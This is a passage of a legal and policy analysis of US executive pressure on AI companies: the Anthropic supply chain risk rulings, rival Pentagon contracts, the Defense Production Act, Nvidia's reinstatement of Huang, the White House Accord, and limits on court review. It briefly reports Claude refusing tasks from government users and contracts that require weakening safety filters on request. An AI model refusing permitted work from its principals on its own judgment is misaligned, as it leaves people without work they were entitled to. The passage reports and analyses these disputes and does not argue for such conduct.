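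The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly, and Lin found that it had not proved this. The two restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and gave the company high security clearances. Michael's March 4 email also suggested to her that officials did not really see Anthropic as a saboteur and would have quietly made a deal after punishing it in public. At the hearing, she asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

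The other findings by Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, depended less on motive. She read § 3252 as covering covert attacks, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Hegseth had declared that no less intrusive measures were available, but he discussed none in his determination or his notices to Congress. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it while he was negotiating with the company. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorized the secondary boycott. Lin also held that the government should have let Anthropic respond before it acted, since the company could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access.

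Anthropic lost its broadest claim against the president, that Trump had no authority to tell every agency to stop using its products. Judge Lin held that the company had not shown this. Her ruling therefore limits the reasons for which a president may cut off a supplier, but does much less to limit a president's general power to direct what agencies buy.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

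The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On April 8 a three-judge panel refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case continued. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They were unwilling to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. They did agree to hear the case quickly, and held oral argument on May 19.

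Republican presidents had appointed all three judges (Ars Technica, *Trump-appointed judges refuse to block Trump blacklisting of Anthropic AI tech*, 2026). Trump appointed Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, who had both served in his first administration. They formed the majority on September 25, and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Katsas held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, he accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, but he thought § 4713 did not require one. He read "sabotage" and "maliciously" as describing some kinds of supply-chain risk without limiting the broader word "manipulate". He therefore considered how a supplier affected its product, whatever its reason.

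Katsas also thought the Pentagon's concern was reasonable given the facts. Claude had refused tasks from government users, and the disagreement over the overseas operation had left officials unsure what Claude would do. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his fear that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage" as expected.

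Lin had described the usage policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its contract through training. Both can be right, since Anthropic cannot control a deployed model but can shape the next one before delivery. Katsas's reading would apply widely, however, because AI developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests. It could also cover a model trained to refuse unlawful orders, if the executive disagreed with the developer about what was unlawful.

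Henderson argued that the majority had read "manipulate" in isolation. Judges often interpret a general term at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before it, which here were "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She would have limited the law to deceptive or subversive manipulation. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor that enforced a lawful restriction in good faith would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. The National Law Review's analysis extends her point to ordinary software companies, which might count as risks if they could cut off service for non-payment or send out updates.

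The difference in wording explains why the two courts disagreed about the statutes, but not why they disagreed about the Constitution. Katsas concluded that Anthropic had lost its place because it refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy. He pointed out that the Pentagon had tolerated that advocacy for years and had kept negotiating even after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI. Lin took the continued negotiations as evidence of retaliation.

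The courts disagreed partly because they reviewed different measures. Katsas reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which a failed negotiation could plausibly explain. Lin also reviewed a ban on civilian agencies' use of Claude and a boycott by contractors, which the failed negotiation explains much less well. Her evidence of punishment is strongest for those two measures. But she also struck down the § 3252 designation as retaliation, and its purpose was close to that of the designation Katsas upheld, so the courts still disagree about why Hegseth acted.

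The courts also differed over whether Anthropic should have had a hearing first. Lin relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's own August 18 ruling in favor of Hesai, a Chinese technology company. That ruling required the government to show a company its unclassified evidence and let it respond before labeling it a Chinese military company. Five weeks later, Katsas found that notifying Anthropic afterward was enough because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly.

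### Could the Pentagon have simply stopped buying Claude?

Anthropic never claimed a right to the Pentagon's business. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) said that the department could choose its contractors, negotiate its terms and manage its subcontractors by ordinary means. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier. If the danger was that Claude might fail in combat, the Pentagon could have removed it from combat systems without calling the company a threat to the nation.

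The government replied that other contractors might still build Claude into what they sold to the Pentagon. This is a real difficulty, but Michael did not mention it in his memo. Lin pointed out that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred. Those rules have conditions and procedures, so Hegseth may not have been able to use them quickly. The Pentagon could also have prohibited Claude in contracts for the particular weapons and intelligence systems it was worried about.

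Katsas accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow and expensive review of each system that used Claude. He also doubted that the designation had hurt Anthropic more than an ordinary termination for the same stated security reasons would have. The company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion.

The argument that the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude is very strong against the February directives. A fear about combat systems does not explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why a military supplier could not use it for unrelated work. The argument is weaker against the narrower designation under § 4713, because removing Claude from subcontractors' work is harder than ending a contract. Even there, the claim of urgency looks doubtful, because the Pentagon planned to use Claude for another six months and, according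 to the BBC's sources, still had it in Maven in October. The government could answer that its difficulty in removing Claude shows how dangerous its dependence had become. That is a good reason to look for another supplier early, but it does not explain why Anthropic could not have had a few days to respond.

### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same panel or en banc, before all the court's active judges. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argued that the majority had stretched a law about hostile foreign actors to cover almost any government contractor, that Hegseth had bypassed the law's protections for suppliers, that the ruling conflicted with the circuit's own precedents on due process, and that the panel had ignored direct evidence of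 retaliation.

Anthropic has broad outside support. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the amicus briefs, which outsiders file to advise the court. Supporters of Anthropic include 149 former judges, former secretaries of the military services, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, several technology trade associations and a group of Catholic theologians. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in their personal capacities. Thayer filed the only brief listed for the government. The range of supporters suggests that the ruling worries people well beyond the AI industry, although it is weak evidence of how the judges will vote.

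The government opposed the petition on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to reconcile with Henderson's dissent, or with the fact that lawyers are advising other contractors about how the ruling affects them. The petition was still pending then, and the full court grants few such requests.

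The Pentagon can keep excluding Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it until a court rules otherwise. Lin's permanent injunction still protects Anthropic from the measures she reviewed. A second analysis in the National Law Review advises contractors to treat the § 4713 order as still in effect, because Anthropic's victory in California does not remove it.

### How much power did refusal give Anthropic?

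Anthropic kept both of its restrictions, and the Pentagon did not carry out its threat to force the company to drop them. By refusing in public, Amodei also told Congress and voters about a contract demand they might otherwise have heard little about. A company can refuse publicly without waiting for a court or a legislative majority, if it is willing to accept the consequences.

But the refusal applied only to Anthropic's own models, and the military could still use other suppliers' AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic could withhold future models, but it had almost no power to supervise the ones it had already delivered. It could not see officials' prompts, so it could not check whether they were respecting its terms while they continued to use Claude.

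Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defense-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic's growth since then suggests that a leading AI company can survive without the Pentagon as a customer. But Lin's injunction suspended the boycott within a month, so that growth doesn't show that Anthropic could have survived the whole boycott. A smaller company that depended on defense contracts might have given in before a judge could act.

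After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a company can still refuse the Pentagon's terms, but the Pentagon may treat restrictions built into the company's product as a reason to exclude it from defense work, even if the company adopted them openly and in good faith. The next supplier therefore has more to lose by refusing. Lin's ruling gives a company some protection from punishment beyond that exclusion, especially when officials publicly announce a political motive, but more careful officials would leave less evidence of one.

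Neither court decided whether the Defense Production Act lets a president force a developer to supply a model without usage restrictions, or to train one that refuses less. Hegseth could exclude Anthropic instead of compelling it because he had other suppliers. A president who needed a capability that only one company had would have a stronger reason to try compulsion, and that company would have no ruling from this dispute to rely on.

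## How much pressure can the executive put on other AI companies?

The Pentagon lost one supplier when Anthropic refused, but it could still get AI from other companies. Elon Musk's company xAI had agreed a few days earlier to put its Grok model on classified systems. OpenAI signed an agreement on February 27, 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out, and Google followed in April.

The Pentagon could therefore replace one company's model with another's. Any large buyer would want that option. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said of the Google deal that avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority. But the ability to switch also weakens the position of a company that objects on principle. Warren cites a press report that officials hoped the May 2026 deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations.

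Suppose four companies could each supply what the military wants, and each has a 50% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, there is only a 6% chance that all four refuse. In practice, they watch one another. Once one accepts, the others have less reason to hold out, because refusing would lose them the business without stopping the use they object to. But replacing a supplier takes longer than this suggests. Claude was still running in Maven months after Hegseth excluded it.

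### The terms that rivals accepted

More is publicly known about OpenAI's contract than about the others because the company published extracts. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states the three red lines that OpenAI repeated in its July principles. The contract itself allows use for "all lawful purposes" and then adds limits.

The contract's limit on weapons is narrower than the red line, which rules out any use of the model to direct autonomous weapons. The contract stops the model from independently directing them only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the department writes its own policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed. But the clause gives a date only for the directive on testing such weapons, not for the laws and policies requiring human control. OpenAI also cites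 as a safeguard that its models run only in the cloud. This prevents a drone from carrying its own copy, but a cloud model could still help choose targets.

The limit on surveillance became stronger on March 2, after a public backlash. It now prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through personal data bought from brokers. The mention of purchased data matters because legal experts believe the government may lawfully buy such data and analyze it with AI (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). The Pentagon also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate contract.

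Google's reported terms are looser. The contract states that Google's models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording does not legally bind the Pentagon. According to 9to5Google, the contract gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" and requires it to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

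| Company | Permitted use | Limits on surveillance and weapons | Who controls the safety filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Bans deliberate surveillance of Americans; limits weapons where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI, by its own account |
| Google | Any lawful purpose | States what the model "should not be used for" | Google, but it must adjust them on request |
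| xAI | All lawful use | Not public | Not public |
| Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon | Similar to the above | Not public | Not public |

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee something about surveillance and that Google's did not. But he said OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so clauses elsewhere might undermine the guarantee. The contract papers that Biddle obtained don't settle the matter. The government completely blacked out a section of OpenAI's contract headed "System Oversight". The Google and xAI papers contain no such section, but the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks.

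OpenAI also disputes that it ever accepted the phrase "minimal refusal rates". It told Biddle that the Pentagon had proposed the phrase in a draft and then agreed to remove it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later.

OpenAI's real advantage over the others is that it runs the filters around its model, so it could see and block a violation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren. But OpenAI may not keep that control. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic, a future secretary might argue that OpenAI's filters also "manipulate" a product the military depends on.

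### Contracts and compulsion

Procurement is the executive's most ordinary means of pressure. The 2025 contracts were modest for companies of this size, but Biddle's documents show that the companies could also receive briefings on military missions and threats, and that they agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy. A company that gives up its contract loses that access and influence. After February 2026, companies also had to consider what Hegseth had done to Anthropic, and Nolan notes that Google could cite the legal and business risks of refusing.

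The Defense Production Act would let the president go further. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that the president can put the government's orders ahead of other customers', require a company to accept a contract, and allocate goods and services on whatever conditions he considers necessary. Agencies use the first power regularly but have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when the government rationed metals such as copper. The Act also let the government requisition property until Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

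The law is unclear on whether the government can demand the same model without the developer's contractual limits. The government could argue that the product is unchanged and only the terms of sale differ. The company could answer that its restrictions are part of the service, and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power favors the government.

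A demand to retrain the model so that it refuses less would be harder to defend. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the Act's regulations normally let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Courts have also recently been skeptical when the executive claims vast powers under vague statutes. The government's best reply is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology.

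The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request. The government would start from a better position here, because that dispute arose under a much weaker law. A developer could also claim that the First Amendment protects its choices in training a model, a question no court has resolved. Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* cites experts who say that either demand would be unprecedented in the Act's history.

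Refusing an order can be a crime, so a company that received one would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order within days. Many companies would settle before that. As Rozenshtein points out, Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed a company's behavior. The threat did not change Anthropic's behavior, but Anthropic had unusually firm views and other customers.

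Congress may also narrow the Act. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would add conditions to the priority and allocation powers. Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026. But The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reported that Trump invoked its financing powers for oil projects on October 22, so the administration evidently considers the Act in force.

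### Licenses, shares, mergers and favors

Export licensing gives the executive leverage over companies that sell nothing to the military. In April 2025 the administration restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip made by Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips. Nvidia put the cost at $5.5 billion, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it has Trump administration green light*. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months and met Trump in the Oval Office in July. Within days, Nvidia said the government would license the sales. Officials linked the reversal to a trade deal over rare earth magnets, while people familiar with the reversal credited Huang, according to Mukherjee (2025) in *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump*.

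In this case the company changed the president's mind. But billions of dollars had depended on a decision that officials could make or reverse in a week, and a company executive in that position has good reason to avoid public quarrels with the White House.

The government can also become a shareholder. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, roughly two weeks after Trump called on Intel's chief executive to resign. It agreed not to take a board seat and to vote with the board on most matters. Those terms give it little formal control, but a chief executive may hesitate to defy a large shareholder that also regulates the company and buys from it. The disputes of 2026 did not involve a comparable stake in OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

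Merger review is a slower threat. Large companies must notify the government before they merge, and the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission can sue to block the deal. A president who controlled both agencies could delay a rival's purchase or approve a friend's. Trump said in July 2025 that he had considered a different antitrust action, breaking up Nvidia, "before I learned the facts here". He dropped the idea after aides told him it would be difficult. A judge would have to approve blocking a merger or breaking up a company, which makes merger review a weaker threat than an export license.

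Personal favor is the hardest form of pressure to document. Warren asked Hegseth whether any Pentagon official had communicated with Donald Trump Jr. about the award to the startup Reflection, but she presented no evidence that anyone had. Favor can also be short-lived. According to Mukherjee, Musk and Apple's Tim Cook had lost standing with Trump by mid-2025, when Huang was gaining it.

### The reinstatement of Jensen Huang

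Huang resigned from Nvidia on November 12, 2026, after admitting to an affair with a Chinese businesswoman whom some people suspected of being a spy. Five days later Harvey Jones, who chairs the board, signaled that Nvidia had no plans for his return. On November 23, the board voted unanimously to reinstate him, according to Khaama Press's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention*.

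Trump had publicly called for Huang's reinstatement the night before. An Associated Press report carried by WFTV, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, quotes him as saying, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." He said his administration had assured Nvidia that Huang's return raised no national security concerns. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes a statement in which the board confirmed that it had "received input from senior levels of the United States government". It is therefore well established that officials pressed the board.

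What officials said in private is not publicly known. Reuters reported that Vice President JD Vance contacted directors, and an anonymous source described his role to the Associated Press. Trump would not say whether he had called into the board meeting. Nobody has produced evidence that officials threatened Nvidia or promised it anything. The suspicions about the businesswoman are also unproven. The attorney general said in November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion, and investigations into whether advanced chips reached China continue.

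It is also unclear whether the pressure decided the outcome. Trump's statement is partly a boast. Nvidia's shares had fallen to just over half of their October record, and many employees and investors had signed a petition for Huang's return. The shares rose 31% on the day he came back. Directors who cared only about the share price might have made the same decision without any pressure from the White House.

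The president's motives are also disputed. He conceded that the falling stock market had "probably" influenced him. Reuters reported that he owns Nvidia shares, and Representative Robert Garcia objected that a president who has invested in a company should stay out of its board's decisions. Members of both parties in Congress are asking who spoke to the board.

The episode is weak evidence that a president could force a board to act against its shareholders' interests, because this decision made shareholders richer. Still, Huang now has reason to be grateful to a president who regulates Nvidia's exports. AI developers have few alternatives to Nvidia's chips, so a president with influence over Nvidia might be able to pressure them indirectly, although there is no evidence that anyone has tried.

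### What the White House Accord requires

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, assign an internal team to check those controls, hire an independent outside evaluator, and have a board committee supervise all three.

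The accord names no common auditor and sets no standard test, so each company can choose its own auditor and test. It is not legally enforceable. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force five days later, but nothing released by early October gave it a role in enforcing the accord, El Cronista reported.

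All four layers concern how a company controls its own models. None limits what the executive may ask a company to build or how the executive may use a model after delivery. An outside evaluator might notice that a developer had weakened a model's refusals for a government customer, but the accord doesn't require the evaluator to tell Congress or the public.

The accord might still make companies more dependent on the president. They can leave it without breaking any law, but leaving would offend the president, who also controls export licenses and military contracts. The Force's four members include Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.

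### Why a company might still say no

Customers gave OpenAI a reason to resist the Pentagon in March 2026. Some boycotted ChatGPT after the Pentagon deal, and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologized for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic", and within days the company had new contract language on surveillance. The Pentagon accepted the change, so pressure from outside government can improve a contract even after a company has signed it. The Pentagon may have agreed partly because it had just lost Anthropic and wanted the OpenAI deal to last.

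Investors are a less reliable source of independence because they want a company to be profitable, which may mean either resisting the executive or pleasing it. Nvidia's shareholders did very well when the board did what the president wanted.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. That protects directors who want to refuse the executive's demands, but it doesn't oblige them to refuse, and they still have to consider what the executive could do to the company.

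Employees were once a strong check at Google. In 2018 thousands signed a petition against Project Maven, then a program for analyzing drone footage, and several resigned. Google chose not to renew the contract. In 2026 about a thousand employees signed a letter against the classified deal, and management told staff that the company "proudly" works with the military.

Google's staff have lost leverage since Maven. Laura Nolan, who resigned over that project, told Fortune that cost-cutting and layoffs have weakened tech workers' position and made it harder for them to organize. She also said Google closed many internal mailing lists after Maven. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said many colleagues did not know the deal existed. Management could also point to rivals that had accepted similar terms, which it could not do in 2018. Workers had urged Amazon and Microsoft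 to back Anthropic's stance in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, but both companies had signed classified agreements by May.

If AI takes over more of the engineering, staff will have even less leverage, because companies will need fewer of them. For now, a few senior researchers may have more influence than a thousand signatories, since rivals would gladly hire them. Internal review also still has some effect. In February 2026, Google withdrew from a Pentagon contest to build drone swarms after an ethics review, two months before it signed the broader deal.

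### The case against corporate vetoes

Some critics of military AI, like the Pentagon, object to companies setting limits on its use. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told Biddle that it was worrying for private corporations to make "determinations in warfare that are ultimately state obligations". She was concerned about the safeguards companies impose as well as the targets their models recommend. The public doesn't elect a company's directors, who can change its policy on surveillance or weapons without a public vote or hearing. Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons from its website in February 2025.

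Companies can also gain power over the state by cooperating with it. Under the 2025 contracts, AI developers agreed to forecast the risks of future models for the Pentagon. Khlaaf sees a conflict of interest in letting them judge the dangers of their own products, and their advice could easily favor buying more. OpenAI's engineers may also work alongside military commands. A president with such advisers might come to depend on a few suppliers even if they never refuse a request.

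The usual defense of letting companies limit how the government uses their AI is that a seller may decline a sale and the government can buy elsewhere. This defense works well as long as substitutes exist, but substitutes also make a company's refusal a poor check on a president. If only one company could supply a capability, its refusal might stop an unlawful program, but it could also stop a lawful one that voters had chosen. Anyone who wants companies to restrain the executive has to accept some risk that they will block lawful programs too.

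This problem would be smaller if companies published their terms before a sale, kept no hidden means of control afterward, and refused only tasks that are clearly unlawful or that their models can't perform safely. Even then, a company would be making decisions about surveillance and war that a legislature should make. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should write those rules. If it had, Anthropic might have sold to the military without separate restrictions, and Hegseth would have had less reason to threaten the company.

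## What can the courts stop, and how fast?

To win in court, a challenger needs standing, a cause of action, evidence and a remedy that the judge has power to grant. Anthropic could sue within days because Hegseth announced what he was doing to it. It could also show a judge the business it had lost and officials' public insults. If a government model secretly flagged a traveler's records, the traveler would usually have none of this.

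### What a challenger has to show

Standing means the challenger has suffered, or is about to suffer, a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. The requirement keeps judges from ruling on policy in the abstract, but it is a serious obstacle when the injury is secret. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They regularly spoke to people the government was likely to be watching, and some had started flying overseas to talk in person. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they lacked standing because they could not show that interception of their own calls was "certainly impending", and money spent to avoid surveillance they only feared did not count as an injury. The majority also worried that a terrorist could otherwise sue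 to find out whether the government was watching him.

The Court never decided whether the surveillance was constitutional. AI could create the same problem at home. Suppose an agency used a model to score millions of Americans as security risks, then searched the luggage of those with high scores. Each search would seem ordinary, so the traveler would have no reason to suspect that a model was involved. A leak can give people the evidence they need to sue. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled against the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The American Civil Liberties Union could bring that case because it was a Verizon customer and Edward Snowden had leaked an order that made Verizon hand over its records.

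Even a challenger with standing may not get the evidence. The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold information whose disclosure would endanger national security. The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), arose from the crash of a bomber carrying secret equipment, which killed several civilians. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the accident report from their widows without requiring a judge to read it first. When the report became public about half a century later, it described poor maintenance and contained little that looked secret, although a later court declined to call the secrecy claim a fraud. If a case cannot proceed without the secret evidence, a court may dismiss it. In 2021, a federal appeals court did so in a suit against the National Security Agency by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia.

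To sue, a person needs a cause of action, which is a legal rule entitling them to bring that kind of suit. People usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, but the president is not an agency. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court declined to review a president's decision to close the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, and said that a president who exceeds his authority under a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Two panels of the D.C. Circuit read that case broadly in August 2025 and ruled for the administration on foreign aid and on layoffs at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, according to *D.C. Circuit Review*, a column on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog. If other courts follow them, it will matter whether a president acts personally or through an agency, and a White House could choose whichever is harder to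 challenge.

### The benefit of the doubt

Judges ordinarily presume that officials have acted properly and for the reasons they gave, unless clear evidence shows otherwise. This "presumption of regularity" can end a case before the challenger sees any internal documents. Judges defer even more on national security. In 1827 the Supreme Court accepted a president's judgment that there was an invasion and that he could call out the New York militia. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), it said courts should be reluctant to second-guess security clearance decisions.

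Judges have good reasons to defer to officials. Judges do not receive daily intelligence, voters cannot remove them, and a mistaken order could cost lives. But deference works well only when officials supply accurate facts. In the fall of 2025 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, cleared the way for troops in Portland, Oregon. It relied partly on data that the Justice Department later admitted was false, as the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026) reports.

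Some judges have stopped giving the government the benefit of the doubt. *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (2025), a study that the legal site Just Security has kept updating, had found 90 cases by March 2026 in which judges distrusted the government's information or statements. One magistrate judge wrote, "High deference is out; trust, but verify is in." But a judge would find it hard to verify an agency's claims if the agency defended a decision by citing a classified model's output. The judge would need the model, the prompt and the data, and the agency could claim that all three were secret.

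### Relief for whom?

A court order blocking a federal policy may now protect only the people who sued. Until 2025 a single district judge could block a policy everywhere in the country, and judges had issued at least 25 of these nationwide injunctions against the second Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court limits nationwide injunctions in Trump birthright citizenship case*. In *Trump v. CASA*, decided 6–3 on June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court held that such orders probably exceed the power Congress gave the courts. The case arose from Trump's attempt to end automatic citizenship for some children born in the United States. The government asked the justices only to make the orders against that policy cover fewer people, not to decide whether the policy was lawful, as Weil's *Supreme Court Ends Universal Injunctions* (2025) points out.

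Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the ruling makes constitutional guarantees "meaningful in name only" for anyone who has not sued. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who wrote for the majority, replied that when the executive acts unlawfully, "the answer is not for the court to exceed its power, too", according to SCOTUSblog. Barrett's side also has a practical argument, because opponents of a policy could file in several courts and needed only one sympathetic judge, while the government had to win everywhere. This happened to presidents of both parties. Anthropic had the reverse problem because Hegseth had designated it under two laws, so "the government only had to win once", as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes.

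Judges can still grant broad relief if a single plaintiff needs it for a complete remedy, or if many people sue together as a class. Within two weeks of *CASA*, a federal judge in New Hampshire certified a nationwide class of affected children and blocked the citizenship order again. Class actions might suit some cases about AI, because class members must have a legal or factual question in common, and people judged by a model that applies the same criteria to everyone would have one. But someone has to find out about the model before anyone can propose a class.

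### Tariffs

The Supreme Court's most expensive ruling against Trump concerned his tariffs. From February 2025 he taxed imports from nearly every country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president regulate commerce during emergencies caused by foreign threats. On February 20, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that the act does not authorize tariffs (Howe 2026, *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs*). Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* explains that a power to "regulate" imports does not necessarily include the power to tax them, which the Constitution gives to Congress. Barrett and Neil Gorsuch, both Trump appointees, joined Chief Justice John Roberts and the three liberal justices. The same reasoning would help an AI company if a president stretched some other emergency law to use against it.

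Trump ended the tariffs by executive order. The same day, he announced a 10% tariff on most imports under a different law, which limits such tariffs to 150 days. He obeyed the ruling but kept much of the policy for a while.

The ruling also came late. Lower courts had found the tariffs unlawful in 2025, but they suspended their own orders during the appeals in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, so the government kept collecting. It took in an estimated $175 billion or more, according to Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026), and the justices did not say whether it had to pay the money back. By April importers could claim refunds, but only if they filed for them, according to Ayar's *Supreme Court Tariff Ruling* (2026). Shoppers who paid higher prices cannot file, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh noted in dissent that some importers might already have passed the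 cost on to others.

### Troops

The National Guard cases are more relevant to the fear of automated forces because they concern soldiers. In June 2025 Trump took command of 4,000 members of California's National Guard after protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids. He used a law that applies during a rebellion or when the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". District Judge Charles Breyer quickly blocked the deployment, but three Ninth Circuit judges suspended his order and held that courts owed the president "a great level of deference".

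In October 2025 Trump called up 300 members of the Illinois National Guard for duty in and around Chicago. A district judge blocked the deployment five days later, and the appeals court left that order in place. On December 23 the Supreme Court refused, 6–3, to lift it. The majority in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025) concluded that "regular forces", in the law Trump had used, probably means the US military. On that reading, a president can use it only where the military may legally enforce the laws but is unable to do so. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 usually forbids soldiers from enforcing the law, and the government had not shown that any exception applied.

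The ruling is narrow. The majority did not decide whether courts may review a president's own findings about an emergency. It also did not rule on the Insurrection Act, a much stronger law that lets presidents use troops against rebellion and serious unrest. Kavanaugh agreed with the result on narrower grounds. He worried that the majority's reading might leave the president unable to call up the Guard under this law even if a mob were about to storm a federal courthouse in Philadelphia and regular troops could not arrive in time. He also warned that presidents might respond to the ruling by using regular soldiers more. Justice Samuel Alito objected that the Court had decided the case on an argument that Illinois had given up in the lower courts.

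A week later Trump said he was removing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, but that federal forces would return, "perhaps in a much different and stronger form" (JURIST's *Trump pulls National Guard out of Chicago, Los Angeles, and Portland* (2026)). He gave up little. Judges had already blocked his efforts in those cities, and he kept troops in Washington (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Abandons National Guard Push in Chicago, LA, Portland*). Two weeks before the announcement, a D.C. Circuit panel had allowed the Washington deployment to continue, reasoning that the president probably has special power over the Guard in a federal district (PBS's *Appeals court says Trump's National Guard deployment in Washington can continue* (2025)).

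The Los Angeles case ended only on October 23, 2026, when the three judges who had let the deployment go ahead ruled 2–1 that it was unlawful. The majority, which included a Trump appointee, held that Trump's claim of a rebellion was not "within a range of honest judgment". FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules* (2026) reported that the administration had tried to drop its appeal. California's attorney general accused the administration of trying to preserve its right to call up the state's troops again.

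### What happens during an appeal

California and Illinois both won in court, but Los Angeles had federal troops for months and Chicago largely did not. The difference was a stay, an order that suspends a ruling or an official act while a case continues. When a judge blocks a policy, a slow appeal hurts the executive unless a higher court grants a stay, in which case the delay hurts the challenger.

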